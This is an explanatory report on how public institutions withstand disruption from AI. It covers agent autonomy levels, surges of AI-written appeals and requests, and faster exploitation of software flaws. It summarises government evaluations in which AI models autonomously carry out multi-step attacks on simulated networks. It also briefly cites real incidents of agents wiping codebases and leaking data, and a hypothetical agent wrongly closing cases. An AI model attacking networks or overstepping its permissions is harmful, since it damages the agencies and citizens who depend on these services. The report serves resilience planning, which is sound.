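# Resilience of Public Institutions to General-Purpose and Autonomous AI

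## Public institutions, AI agents and the meaning of resilience

Public institutions are the bodies through which a state pays benefits, collects tax, confirms people's identities, keeps registers of births, land and companies, settles disputes and sends ambulances. Much of this work is receiving information, checking it against rules and issuing a decision or a payment, and AI systems can now do a growing part of it. They can also disrupt it. A claimant can use an AI system to draft an appeal in minutes, and an agency that lets an AI system change its records may spread a mistake faster than its staff can find it. The resilience of public institutions to AI is their ability to keep essential functions going during such disruptions, to recover, and to adapt afterwards.

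Some public functions tolerate interruption better than others. A court can postpone most hearings by a week, but a household that lives on benefits may be unable to pay its rent if a payment is late, and an emergency control room can tolerate only minutes of interruption. Few people use identity services and registers directly, but other offices depend on them. If the population register goes down or fills with false entries, the pension office, the passport office and the courts are all affected.

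When demand suddenly rises tenfold, a firm can raise prices, stop taking orders or drop its least profitable customers, but a public body cannot. It must answer everyone who has a claim on it, including people who write badly or write every day. In most legal systems it must give reasons when it decides against someone, so it cannot clear a backlog by refusing people without explanation. Statutes also set deadlines for many of its decisions. It cannot close either, because no competitor could take over work such as issuing passports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, accordingly lists public administration as critical infrastructure, alongside food, energy and transport.

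### Agents and degrees of autonomy

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task and has no single intended use. A general-purpose model can summarise a medical report, draft a refusal letter and write the program that sends it, whereas a toll-gate camera might only read number plates. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching records, sending messages or changing files. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which advises federal employees, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which may describe a course of action, from an agent, which can attempt to carry it out.

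In an agentic workflow, one or more agents carry out some or all of the steps in a longer piece of work. In one Canadian example, the system checks each incoming application for completeness against the eligibility rules, fetches the relevant files from approved internal systems, and summarises them or recommends an outcome to an official. Ambiguous and borderline files go straight to a person for full review.

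Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or correct it. The Government of Canada illustrates four levels of autonomy with the example of scheduling a meeting. The right-hand column below applies each level to an invented housing-benefit office.

| Level | Scheduling a meeting | Handling a housing-benefit claim (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Software suggests times; a person chooses one and sends the invitations | Software lists the documents missing from a claim; an official decides what to do |
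| 2. Semi-autonomous | The system proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval | The system drafts an award; an official approves it before any money moves |
| 3. High autonomy | On a general instruction the system books the meeting, logs its actions and notifies the user | The system approves and pays simple claims, logs its actions and notifies an official |
| 4. Adaptive autonomy | The system monitors changes in availability, proposes or makes changes within limits and passes exceptions to a person | The system monitors income data, raises or cuts payments within limits and passes exceptions to a person |

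For a public body, the largest step is from level 2 to level 3. At level 2, a person must still approve an action before it takes effect (a "human in the loop"). At level 3, the official learns of the action afterwards, so protection depends on noticing a wrong payment and reversing it. A wrongly booked meeting may need only an apology, but someone whose rent payments are stopped by mistake may lose their tenancy before anyone reads the log.

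The organisation chooses the level, and even the most capable model can run at level 1. The Government of Canada advises that in many federal settings agents work best in narrow internal workflows, with limited permissions and accountable public servants making the final decisions.

The more agents can do, the more tempting it is to give them autonomy, and their abilities have grown quickly. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for the later figure is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks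 and found models weaker at judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Figures from daily work are lower. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents succeeded at 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. None of these figures measures casework. METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically, which *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) criticises as unlike real work, and a disputed disability claim cannot be scored that way.

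### Why accidents may be normal

More capable agents still do things their owners did not intend. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that firms and governments should assume a future of "normal AI accidents". The phrase adapts the title of Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which traced certain disasters to the design of whole systems rather than to the bad part or careless operator that investigators tend to look for.

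Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling, however good their safety devices, since each new device may add interactions of its own. A system is interactively complex when it has so many components that two failures can combine in a way no designer imagined and no operator can work out at the time. In his illustration, the combination starts a fire and also silences the fire alarm. A system is tightly coupled when its processes run very fast and operators cannot switch them off, isolate the failed part or keep the work going some other way. Perrow's example of a complex system without tight coupling is a university, where an accident stays small because there is slack, time to spare and other ways to get things done.

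Jackson applies Perrow's theory to AI agents. Much of their promise lies in adding them to systems that already fit Perrow's description. Agents act fast, which leaves people less time to correct them, and those systems have more links between them than when Perrow wrote. Jackson also amends the theory to include cases where an agent follows apparently clear instructions, in systems its owners believe they understand, and produces a result that causes failures elsewhere. With AI, then, the surprise may not come from two parts failing at once.

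In a hypothetical case from the Government of Canada, an agent in a service centre drafts replies and routes cases. The ticketing system automatically marks a case as resolved after certain reply and routing actions. Neither the drafting nor the automatic closing is harmful alone, but during a surge in demand the agent starts to trigger closures, some clients receive incomplete service, and employees have to reopen the files.

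Traditional administration is complex but loosely coupled. Backlogs, second signatures and appeals desks are slack in Perrow's sense, and they give officials time to catch mistakes. Managers automate partly to remove that slack, because it looks like waste in a budget. Once a death register updates the pension and tax systems immediately, one false entry could stop a living person's income overnight.

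Jackson's argument that accidents are inevitable rests on an analogy with the plants and aircraft Perrow studied. He lists real incidents, including agents that wiped company codebases and leaked sensitive information, and cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. But he grants that the harm so far has been relatively modest and has fallen largely on those who caused it. None of this evidence establishes an accident rate, and his four scenarios, which range from occasional small "fires" to a firestorm whose damage greatly exceeds AI's benefits, are deliberately hypothetical.

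Even if serious accidents are only likely rather than certain, an institution that cannot close needs to know how it will work the day after one. This applies even to an office that uses no AI, because Jackson expects the worse accidents to spread through shared networks and infrastructure to organisations that had no part in them. He argues only that prevention is not enough by itself.

### Measuring resilience

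Prevention tries to stop a disruption from happening. Resilience, in the ordinary sense of the word, concerns what becomes of the service once prevention has failed. A simple formula makes the difference measurable. Let Q(t) be the share of normal service that an institution delivers at time t, so that Q is 1 on an ordinary day and 0 when nothing works. The loss L from a disruption is the shortfall added up from its start, t₀, to full recovery, t₁:

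L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

When time is measured in days, L is measured in service-days, and one service-day equals one day of complete closure. Prevention lowers the chance of a loss, while resilience reduces L when a loss occurs, because Q either falls less or recovers sooner.

In a hypothetical example, a cyberattack immediately cuts a payments agency's service to 40% of normal. The shortfall starts at 0.6 and falls steadily to zero over 10 days, so the total loss is the area of a triangle: ½ × 0.6 × 10 = 3 service-days. In a second example, a wave of machine-written appeals holds the agency at 70% for 20 days, after which service returns to normal at once. This loss is the area of a rectangle: 0.3 × 20 = 6 service-days. The appeals cause twice as much loss of service as the cyberattack, although the cyberattack would get more news coverage.

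The ranking reverses if the disruptions are judged against a minimum service level, the least that a service must deliver during a disruption. Suppose the government has set this minimum at 50%. After the attack, service climbs from 40% by six percentage points a day, so the agency is in breach for the first 40 hours. The congestion never pushes service below the minimum. Planners need both measures, because the depth of the fall matters more for ambulance dispatch, while the total loss of service probably matters more for routine pension reviews.

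Q also has to reflect whether decisions are correct. If it measures only timeliness, it stays at 1 when an agent issues every decision on time but gets a fifth of them wrong. People lose money, and the errors come to light months later, on appeal. An average can also mislead, because 70% may mean that everyone waits somewhat longer or that three people in ten get nothing.

Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to whole societies. They define societal resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the shocks and harms that general-purpose AI may cause. This is broader than the everyday meaning of resilience because resisting includes making a shock less likely. In their cyberattack examples, an organisation resists with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. It absorbs an attack by isolating infected parts of its network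 and running critical work on backup infrastructure, and it recovers by rebuilding from offline copies. It adapts by reporting the incident to a qualified body so that others can learn from it. In the formula, absorbing limits how far Q falls, recovery shortens the disruption, and adaptation reduces the loss from the next one.

Bengio and colleagues present these measures as an extra layer on top of technical safeguards and company risk management, so that protection doesn't depend on any single measure. They add that weakness in one place can undo good preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work. Similarly, a tax office with a flawless recovery plan still can't serve taxpayers online if the identity service they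 use to log in is down.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI-related harms, though experience with disasters, climate and health suggests that such measures reduce vulnerability and speed recovery. Some tools for AI, such as protocols for responding to cyber incidents, are fairly mature, but many others are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. Funding is part of the reason, because everyone benefits from resilience and each party therefore has a motive to leave the spending to others. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for projects that safeguard societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. A government that prepares now is largely borrowing methods developed for floods, epidemics and ordinary cyberattacks, and will have to use exercises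 and trials to learn which of them work for AI.

### Routes of disruption

Some disruptions reach a public institution from outside, through what other people do with AI or what AI does to the economy:

- agentic flooding, a surge of demand on public services that follows when AI makes requests, claims and appeals cheap to produce
- cyberattacks, unauthorised access to records, and impersonation of citizens or officials
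- job losses, which raise benefit claims and cut tax revenue at the same time

Others begin inside, with the institution's own use of AI:

- errors by agents, which can spread through linked records, and which staff may let through out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it
- failure of an AI supplier, including common-cause failure, in which several services stop together because they share a component such as one AI model
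- weaker legal and political restraint, if a government can use agents to carry out orders that officials might have questioned or refused

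## Surges of AI-written requests, complaints and appeals

Many public services have stayed affordable partly because they are tiresome to use. Someone who thinks their council tax is too high has to find out that they can appeal, learn what counts as evidence, write the letter and keep track of the deadlines, and many people give up. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) sorts these burdens into learning the rules, complying with them and the psychological strain of dealing with an office again and again. A chatbot can reduce all three by explaining the rules in plain language, drafting the appeal and answering the follow-up letters.

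Researchers from the Hertie School in Berlin, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the research organisation GovAI use the term "agentic flooding" only for surges that substantially strain a service, including those in which requests become more complex but not more numerous. They count an ordinary chatbot as an agent if it can use tools such as web search, so the term also covers surges produced with much simpler systems than an agent that works through a case file unaided.

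### From cheap filing to a growing queue

In the simplest economic model, a person files when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

p × B > c

Here p is the chance of success, B is what success is worth, and c is the value of the money, time and trouble that filing takes. Suppose an appeal would save a householder £200 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, so it is worth £20 on average. If writing the letter takes an afternoon that she values at £50, she doesn't appeal. Once a chatbot can write it in two minutes, she does, although neither the law nor the strength of her case has changed. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly put the cost of having an AI system write and submit a council tax appeal at about 12p.

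Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that few people calculate like this, but argue that the model often describes whole populations well. Older technology had a similar effect. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%. Firms also have a financial incentive to file claims. Claims-management companies have long used templates to file flight-delay and injury claims in bulk for a share of the payout, and some companies now advertise AI for the same business.

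AI reduces the work of filing a case but not the work of handling it, which often increases. A long complaint used to take longer to write than to read, which kept most complaints short. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) reports that Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, told the Guardian that a typical complaint to a British council had grown from about two pages to about 20, and that the longest she knew of was 200 pages. The complaints are still about missed bin collections, planning and social care, but chatbots tend to turn them into legal claims. Staff then have to check the cited statutes and judgments, which may come from another country or may not exist.

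The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's regulator of information rights, warns public authorities in its guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that people who use AI to write a request, and then to read and answer the authority's replies, can produce long, complex emails at every later stage.

In the UK, an authority has 20 working days to answer a freedom of information request, however many others it receives. *New ICO guidance* (2026), from mySociety, which runs the public request website WhatDoTheyKnow, explains that the 20 days start again if the authority has to ask what the requester meant. An authority can therefore meet every deadline while requesters wait weeks longer, and the delay will not appear in its punctuality figures.

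A hypothetical appeals office shows how quickly a queue can form. The office can decide 1,050 cases a month and normally receives 1,000, so it has about 5% spare capacity. If intake rises to 1,280, the backlog grows by 1,280 − 1,050 = 230 cases a month. If the average case also takes 30% longer to handle, the office can decide only 1,050 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 808 cases a month, and the backlog grows by about 472 a month. The last column of the table assumes that the office takes cases in order of arrival.

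| Situation | New cases a month | Cases the office can decide | Growth of backlog a month | Backlog after a year | Wait for someone who files at the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 1,050 | none | none | none |
| More cases | 1,280 | 1,050 | 230 | 2,760 | 2.6 months |
| Longer cases | 1,000 | 808 | 192 | about 2,310 | 2.9 months |
| More and longer cases | 1,280 | 808 | 472 | about 5,670 | 7 months |

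Longer cases alone strain an office nearly as much as the rise in numbers, so an office that only counts incoming requests will underestimate its problem. When both happen, the effects multiply. The workload rises to 1.28 × 1.3 ≈ 1.66 times normal, and the office would need 58% more capacity to keep up.

The backlog can also last long after the surge ends, because many public bodies run close to capacity for budgetary reasons and have little room to catch up. Suppose that monthly intake drops back to 1,000 after a year at 1,280. The office can then decide 50 more cases a month than it receives, so clearing the 2,760 waiting cases will take more than four and a half years.

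### A search across 12 countries

Schmitz and colleagues investigated whether flooding is already happening in 12 countries, including the UK, the United States, Germany, Brazil and Japan. They covered the same 13 domains in each country, among them benefits, tax, courts, public consultations and freedom of information. For each country and domain, a language model with web search proposed services that might be affected, which produced 2,288 candidates. The model then gathered evidence on each candidate, and separate model calls reviewed the record sceptically, for up to five rounds. One of the researchers made the final decision on each case.

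The dataset included a service only if AI could make filing easier in a specific way, official statements or similar evidence showed that demand had changed, and a government source or reputable third party explicitly said that AI was involved. Eighty-four cases in 11 countries met these conditions, fewer than one in twenty candidates. Of these, 19 involved courts and legal services, 10 involved regulatory complaints and nine involved benefits.

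In 87% of the cases, a person used a language model to write legally sophisticated text with little effort, then submitted it by hand through the usual channel. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. In one German example, some submissions to the social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, exceeded 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence so far of agents that log in to government portals and navigate them on their own. That may be only because such agents are less mature than text generation. But agents could also go unnoticed, because officials recognise AI mainly by its prose. An online form of dates and tick-boxes could look the same whether an agent or a person completed it, and officials would see only a rise in submissions, which could have many causes.

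The dataset cannot show how common flooding is, because the researchers looked for positive cases and did not measure how many services had no surge. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures over time, and some of those series start to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The researchers therefore make no causal claim, but they argue that anyone who doubts AI's involvement must explain why so many sources, in different countries and services, independently made the same mistake. The argument has some force, since government officials themselves pointed to AI in 58 cases. But the officials' judgments were hardly independent, because they had all heard that people use chatbots to write letters. An official with a growing backlog and a few obviously machine-written letters could easily blame AI for the whole increase.

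The study is more useful on exposure, because a government can examine its own services without predicting what AI will do next. The worst-affected services, such as German social courts, British civil money claims and Dutch objections to property valuations, had two things in common. A successful submission was worth money to the claimant or obliged the state to do a lot of work, and the difficulty of filing, rather than any rule, had kept numbers down. Voluntary tax returns are exposed for the same reasons, although each person can file only one a year. Services that accept free text of any length through an open online channel are the easiest to flood.

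The damage so far has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff, calls for larger budgets and proposals to loosen the duty to respond, but they consider operational collapse unlikely.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

Employment tribunals in Great Britain have one of the largest recorded increases in claims. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) counts 14,000 new single claims (those brought by one person) between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. The tribunals closed 6,100, and 70,000 were open at the end of June, a rise of 51%. The ministry does not attribute the increase to AI or any other cause, and warns that the open caseload may be overcounted by about 3%.

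Even if AI were responsible for every extra claim, it would explain less than half of the current gap between claims received and claims closed. A 28% rise to 14,000 implies about 10,900 claims in the same quarter of 2025. Had claims stayed at that level, the tribunals would still have received 4,800 more than they closed, compared with the actual gap of 7,900. They also closed 6% fewer cases than a year earlier. *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026), by lawyers at Penningtons Manches Cooper, attributes many postponed hearings to a lack of judges. The lawyers expect the backlog to worsen from January 2027, when the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal ends and employees qualify for protection sooner.

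In the same statistics, appeals about benefits and child support rose by 55%, to 46,000, while appeals to the immigration and asylum tribunal fell by 21%, even though both groups can use the same chatbots. The number of appeals depends heavily on how many decisions the government issues. The Ministry of Justice, for example, attributes an earlier surge in asylum appeals to the Home Office's effort to clear old claims. Appeals per refusal would therefore be a better guide to AI's influence than total appeals.

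Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport, received 4,005 information requests in the year to March 2025 and answered all but 12 on time, according to its *Minutes of the Audit and Assurance Committee* (2025). Requests rose 19% the following year to a record 4,769, according to Guardian figures repeated by Media Drum World. That was only 5% above the previous record, set in 2023/24, which had an ordinary political cause. London was expanding the zone in which drivers of polluting cars pay a charge, and requests about it rose from 385 to 698 (Transport for London, 2024). TfL has also received more appeals that look machine-written and make technical claims that are often wrong, according to later committee minutes, but we cannot tell from the wording of appeals who or what prompted the additional requests.

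Freedom of information requests to UK government departments rose by 21% in 2025, from 38,536 to 46,545. Martin Rosenbaum, a journalist who specialises in freedom of information, writes in *Asking for more* (2026) that AI is "probably" one cause, because chatbots suggest such requests to people who ask for help with a dispute and then offer to write them. The Information Commissioner's Office says only that AI "may explain" the increase. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for information requests because of AI-generated ones. The cause is disputed there too, and mySociety cites an Australian report when it cautions that nobody has settled whether AI is directly responsible.

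For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen UK organisations that investigate complaints. The figures showed a broad upward trend, but none of the organisations seemed to have formally analysed AI's contribution. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, has examined a small sample of its cases. Its *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* reports that up to a third of the replies to initial assessments in the sample appeared to be wholly or largely AI-written. Some of these replies helped, but others took caseworkers considerable time to verify.

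The evidence is somewhat better for courts because outsiders can read many of the filings. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shah and Levy that found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share of US federal court cases that people bring without a lawyer, and in the average length of those cases. Chatbots replacing lawyers could explain this, but people may also be going without lawyers for other reasons. Some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, but this is the courts' own judgement.

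AI has clearly changed what many of these letters look like and probably accounts for part of the increase in their length. For every British body above, it is still unknown how much of the increase in their number is due to AI. An agency could reduce this uncertainty at little expense by asking on its form whether the person used AI, and by comparing the length, citations and outcomes of filings from before and after 2022.

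### Demand that used to stay hidden

The claims in a surge may be valid. If a chatbot helps someone complete a form that would otherwise have kept them from a benefit they are entitled to, it has corrected a failure of the service. Most cases in Schmitz and colleagues' dataset involve ordinary people acting in good faith. Exceptions include applicants in Brazil who sought disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised campaigns that filed mass challenges to American voters' registrations.

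Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) also advises agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words and make clearer what they need. Employers could already pay for legal help. The anonymous founder of a British technology firm complained to the Guardian that "everyone's got a free lawyer now" after a dismissed employee took the firm to a tribunal. The founder expected the case to cost about £30,000 by the time of the hearing. The firm bears that cost even if the dismissal was fair, but if it was unfair, the former employee can seek a remedy they might not have been able to pursue without AI.

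Official decisions are also wrong often enough to make many challenges worthwhile. Of the benefit and child support appeals that British tribunals decided at a hearing between April and June 2026, 60% ended in the claimant's favour, the same as in the year before. It is too early to tell whether the new appeals are as good as the old ones, because the average case was 37 weeks old when it closed, so most of these appeals date from before the recent rise.

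When the newer appeals reach a hearing, the success rate may well fall, and officials could also misread that. Suppose a tribunal used to hear 1,000 appeals a year and allow 60% of them, or 600. It now hears 1,280 and allows 55%, or 704. The additional 280 appeals were weaker on average, with a success rate of 37%, but 104 of them came from people who were right and would previously have been left with a wrong decision.

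Well-founded claims can cost a government more than unfounded ones because it has to pay them. Governments often budget for benefits assuming that many eligible people will not apply, and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its forecasts on past take-up, as Schmitz and colleagues point out. If AI raises take-up, the additional payments may cost more than processing the forms. A government would then have to decide openly whether it can afford the entitlement it enacted, which it could avoid doing while difficult forms kept people from applying. A rise in claims from job losses would put pressure on the same budgets.

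Some of the extra activity AI generates brings little benefit to anyone. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, mySociety gives the example of a planning dispute, where one side can win only if the other loses. If objectors and developers both use AI to write more, each spends more effort without gaining an advantage, and the planning office has to read all of it. The number of objections also stops being a useful sign of how strongly a neighbourhood feels.

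### What each response costs in access

UK authorities may not refuse a freedom of information request just because AI wrote it. The ICO announced its guidance on 6 May 2026 in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). It stressed that the guidance neither changes the law nor creates new duties. A request that misquotes the law or cites a judgment that doesn't exist can still be valid. Staff may politely correct the requester and ask for clarification. If answering would exceed the legal cost limit, they must help the person narrow the request.

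The ICO also sets out when an authority may consider refusing a request. Examples include someone who uses AI to send repeated requests for much the same information or who only wants to disrupt the authority's work, and a group that sends a high volume of related requests as part of a campaign. These examples all depend on the conduct of particular people, so they offer little help when thousands of unconnected people each send one reasonable request. That is the harder problem if AI has made requests easier for everyone to write. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that the UK's statutory limits were not designed for machine-generated requests.

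**Fees and other friction.** A fee raises c in the formula above and works quickly where a payment system already exists, but it does not select for merit. A £30 fee stops a speculative appeal worth £20 on average, but also a claimant with a 90% chance of recovering £30. A household without £30 to spare may have to abandon a much larger claim. In the immigration and asylum tribunal, 17% of the cases closed between April and June 2026 ended because the appellant had not paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier. Judges allowed 38% of the appeals they decided on the merits, so some of the unpaid appeals would probably have succeeded.

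Governments made submissions harder in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. The Netherlands took a narrower approach, barring intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain types of request while leaving citizens free to object for themselves. Charging people to apply for welfare would be illegal in many jurisdictions. Other barriers become less effective over time, such as picture puzzles, which no longer reliably keep bots off websites. A cap on requests per person stays effective for longer, but it requires secure proof of identity to stop one person from filing under many false names.

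The British government has reportedly considered lowering the cost ceiling for information requests so that authorities could reject more of them as too expensive. Rosenbaum reports that journalists and campaigners say this would probably save little. Authorities could save money by being less obstructive, since 28% of internal reviews now overturn a refusal at least in part.

**Length limits and structured forms.** A page limit prevents 200-page complaints, which a fee does not. Some British ombudsmen now restrict the length of complaints or use online forms with limits on attachments, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. These limits are little burden to AI users, since a chatbot can easily shorten a text. They are harder on people who write without help and have a complicated history to explain, who need a way to ask for more space. Structured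 forms let software check the basic facts before an official opens the file. However, they also hide AI use and may suit future AI agents better than free-form submissions do.

**Triage.** Sorting cases by urgency or importance determines whose cases are delayed, but it does not increase the number an office can decide in a month. mySociety recommends stating the criteria openly and matching them to the purpose of the service. The ICO, for example, prioritises information complaints of wider public benefit. Suspected AI use would be a poor reason to give a case lower priority, because the usual signs (formal language, rigid structure and repeated phrases) are as likely to appear in a submission from a disabled person who needed help with writing as in one from a nuisance complainant. Rejecting submissions in batches, as authorities did with some consultation responses in Germany and Japan,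 saves the most time but carries the highest risk of discarding a point that nobody else made.

**AI-assisted handling.** Authorities introduced their own AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, mostly for a single step such as analysing consultation responses or spotting forged medical certificates. The ICO suggests using AI to sort incoming requests, search records and draft replies in plain English. In the invented office with more and longer cases, the backlog stops growing only when handling time per case falls by 37%, a large saving to expect from a tool that only summarises letters. AI-assisted handling puts no extra burden on applicants, provided that the tools are reliable and a person can still correct the result. The prompts that staff type into an AI tool at work are also records that the public can request.

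**Publishing answers for everyone.** Every request on WhatDoTheyKnow appears online with its answer, so the next person with the same question may not need to ask. As more people use such a system, it will already have answered more of their questions. mySociety, which runs the site, has an interest in recommending this model, but figures from Transport for London also suggest that duplication is substantial. It reported in 2024 that in 26% of the cases where it applied a legal exemption to withhold information, the reason was that the material was already public or soon would be. For complaints, the equivalent is to repair the fault that 300 people have complained about instead of writing 300 replies. This approach does not reduce anyone's access, but publication cannot help someone whose benefit appeal depends on their own medical records.

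An agency can sometimes remove the application altogether. If the state already knows that a family qualifies, it can pay without waiting for a form, as *When AI floods government services* suggests in an article from TNO Vector, part of the Dutch research organisation TNO, to which Schmitz contributed. Payment then doesn't depend on how well the family can apply. This only works if offices can lawfully share data and the budget covers everyone who is eligible.

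The British Academy, which funds research, uses a partial lottery to pick at random among applications that score above a cutoff, instead of ranking them further. If 300 applicants clear the cutoff for 100 grants, each has a one-in-three chance, regardless of their money, the fluency of their prose or any further polishing by AI. The method suits grants and other things that a government may ration, but not pensions or appeals, because those people have a right to a decision on their own case.

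These options also differ in how long they take to introduce. Redesigning a service may need new legislation and take years, while an office can introduce a fee or close an online channel within weeks. Governments that wait until the backlog is growing will therefore tend to choose these faster measures, which keep the poorest applicants out. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that, before a surge, governments rank their services by exposure, connect digital identity to the most exposed ones and get legal advice on which measures the law allows.

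## Cyberattacks, unauthorised access and impersonation

Large software systems almost always contain flaws, and public bodies have long run online services with flaws that nobody had noticed. They were partly protected by the work an attack required. Someone had to discover a flaw, learn how to exploit it and find out which organisations ran the affected software, and each step could take skilled people days or weeks. AI systems can now do much of this work against many organisations at once. As with complaints and appeals, this reduces the effort needed to make each attempt, but not the effort needed to deal with it.

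### The exposure window

When a software company publishes a repair, it also reveals that there was a flaw. Public bodies then have to install the repair before attackers learn to exploit what it fixes. If repair takes R days and exploitation takes X days, both counted from publication, the system is exposed for E days:

E = max(0, R − X)

Suppose a pensions office takes 30 days to patch a software flaw. If attackers need 40 days to exploit the flaw, the office fixes it ten days before they can attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the office is exposed for 28 days, even though it works as fast as before. With one such flaw a month, it would be exposed for most of the year.

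An exposed system may still escape attack. The last column of the table assumes a 1% chance of an attack on each exposed day.

| Repair takes | Exposure if exploitation takes 40 days | Exposure if exploitation takes 2 days | Chance of an attack in the 2-day case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | none | 1 day | 1% |
| 15 days | none | 13 days | 12% |
| 30 days | none | 28 days | 25% |
| 90 days | 50 days | 88 days | 59% |

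Cutting the office's repair time from 30 days to 15 now halves its risk, but the same cut made no difference when attackers took 40 days to exploit a flaw. The risk is greater if an attacker finds the flaw before the software company does. If the attacker starts 20 days before publication and the office takes 30 days after publication to repair the flaw, the attacker has 50 days to use it.

Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Single figures like these don't show how widely the time varies, because attackers ignore many flaws altogether and exploit others within a day. The downward trend is less disputed, and Cyber Daily reports that the cyber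 agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also warn that AI is shortening the time.

### Old systems and unfilled posts

The 90-day row is realistic for many legacy systems, which are so old that their suppliers no longer provide repairs or few people understand the code well enough to change it safely. A decades-old benefits system may also feed dozens of others, so staff have to test every change against all of them, and they cannot risk a failure on the day pensions are due.

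The UK's National Audit Office reported in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable those systems were to attack. One in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or held by temporary staff in 2023–24, which left many departments short of the staff needed to speed up repairs.

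*Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, an advisory to federal bodies from Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework, warns that the most capable AI models increase the danger from known flaws and legacy systems. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026) reports that the advisory tells agencies they don't need such models to stay protected. It directs them to long-neglected basics instead. This is sound advice for an office that already has a list of unrepaired flaws, since a tool that finds more would mainly add to the list.

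### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the institute's tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In short exercises that each test one skill, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

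A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Its staff told each model to attack and gave it access to the network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

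The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control equipment that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could be luck. There is stronger evidence that models can now complete simulated attacks that none could complete before.

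The institute also measures task length much as METR does, but for cyber tasks and at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but the institute cannot tell whether this is the start of a faster trend. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them. It also limits how much computing power each model can use in these tasks, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

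The simulated networks, however, were easier targets than a well-run ministry. They had no staff watching for intruders and little defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Many public bodies have old, thinly staffed networks, so this uncertainty should give them little reassurance.

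### The attack on Britain's benefits department

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Attackers connect AI models to conventional hacking tools, and the models plan steps, examine results and adapt. The NCSC stressed that these attacks exploit old weaknesses and that ordinary attackers already had the same capabilities, but the speed, persistence and low cost are new.

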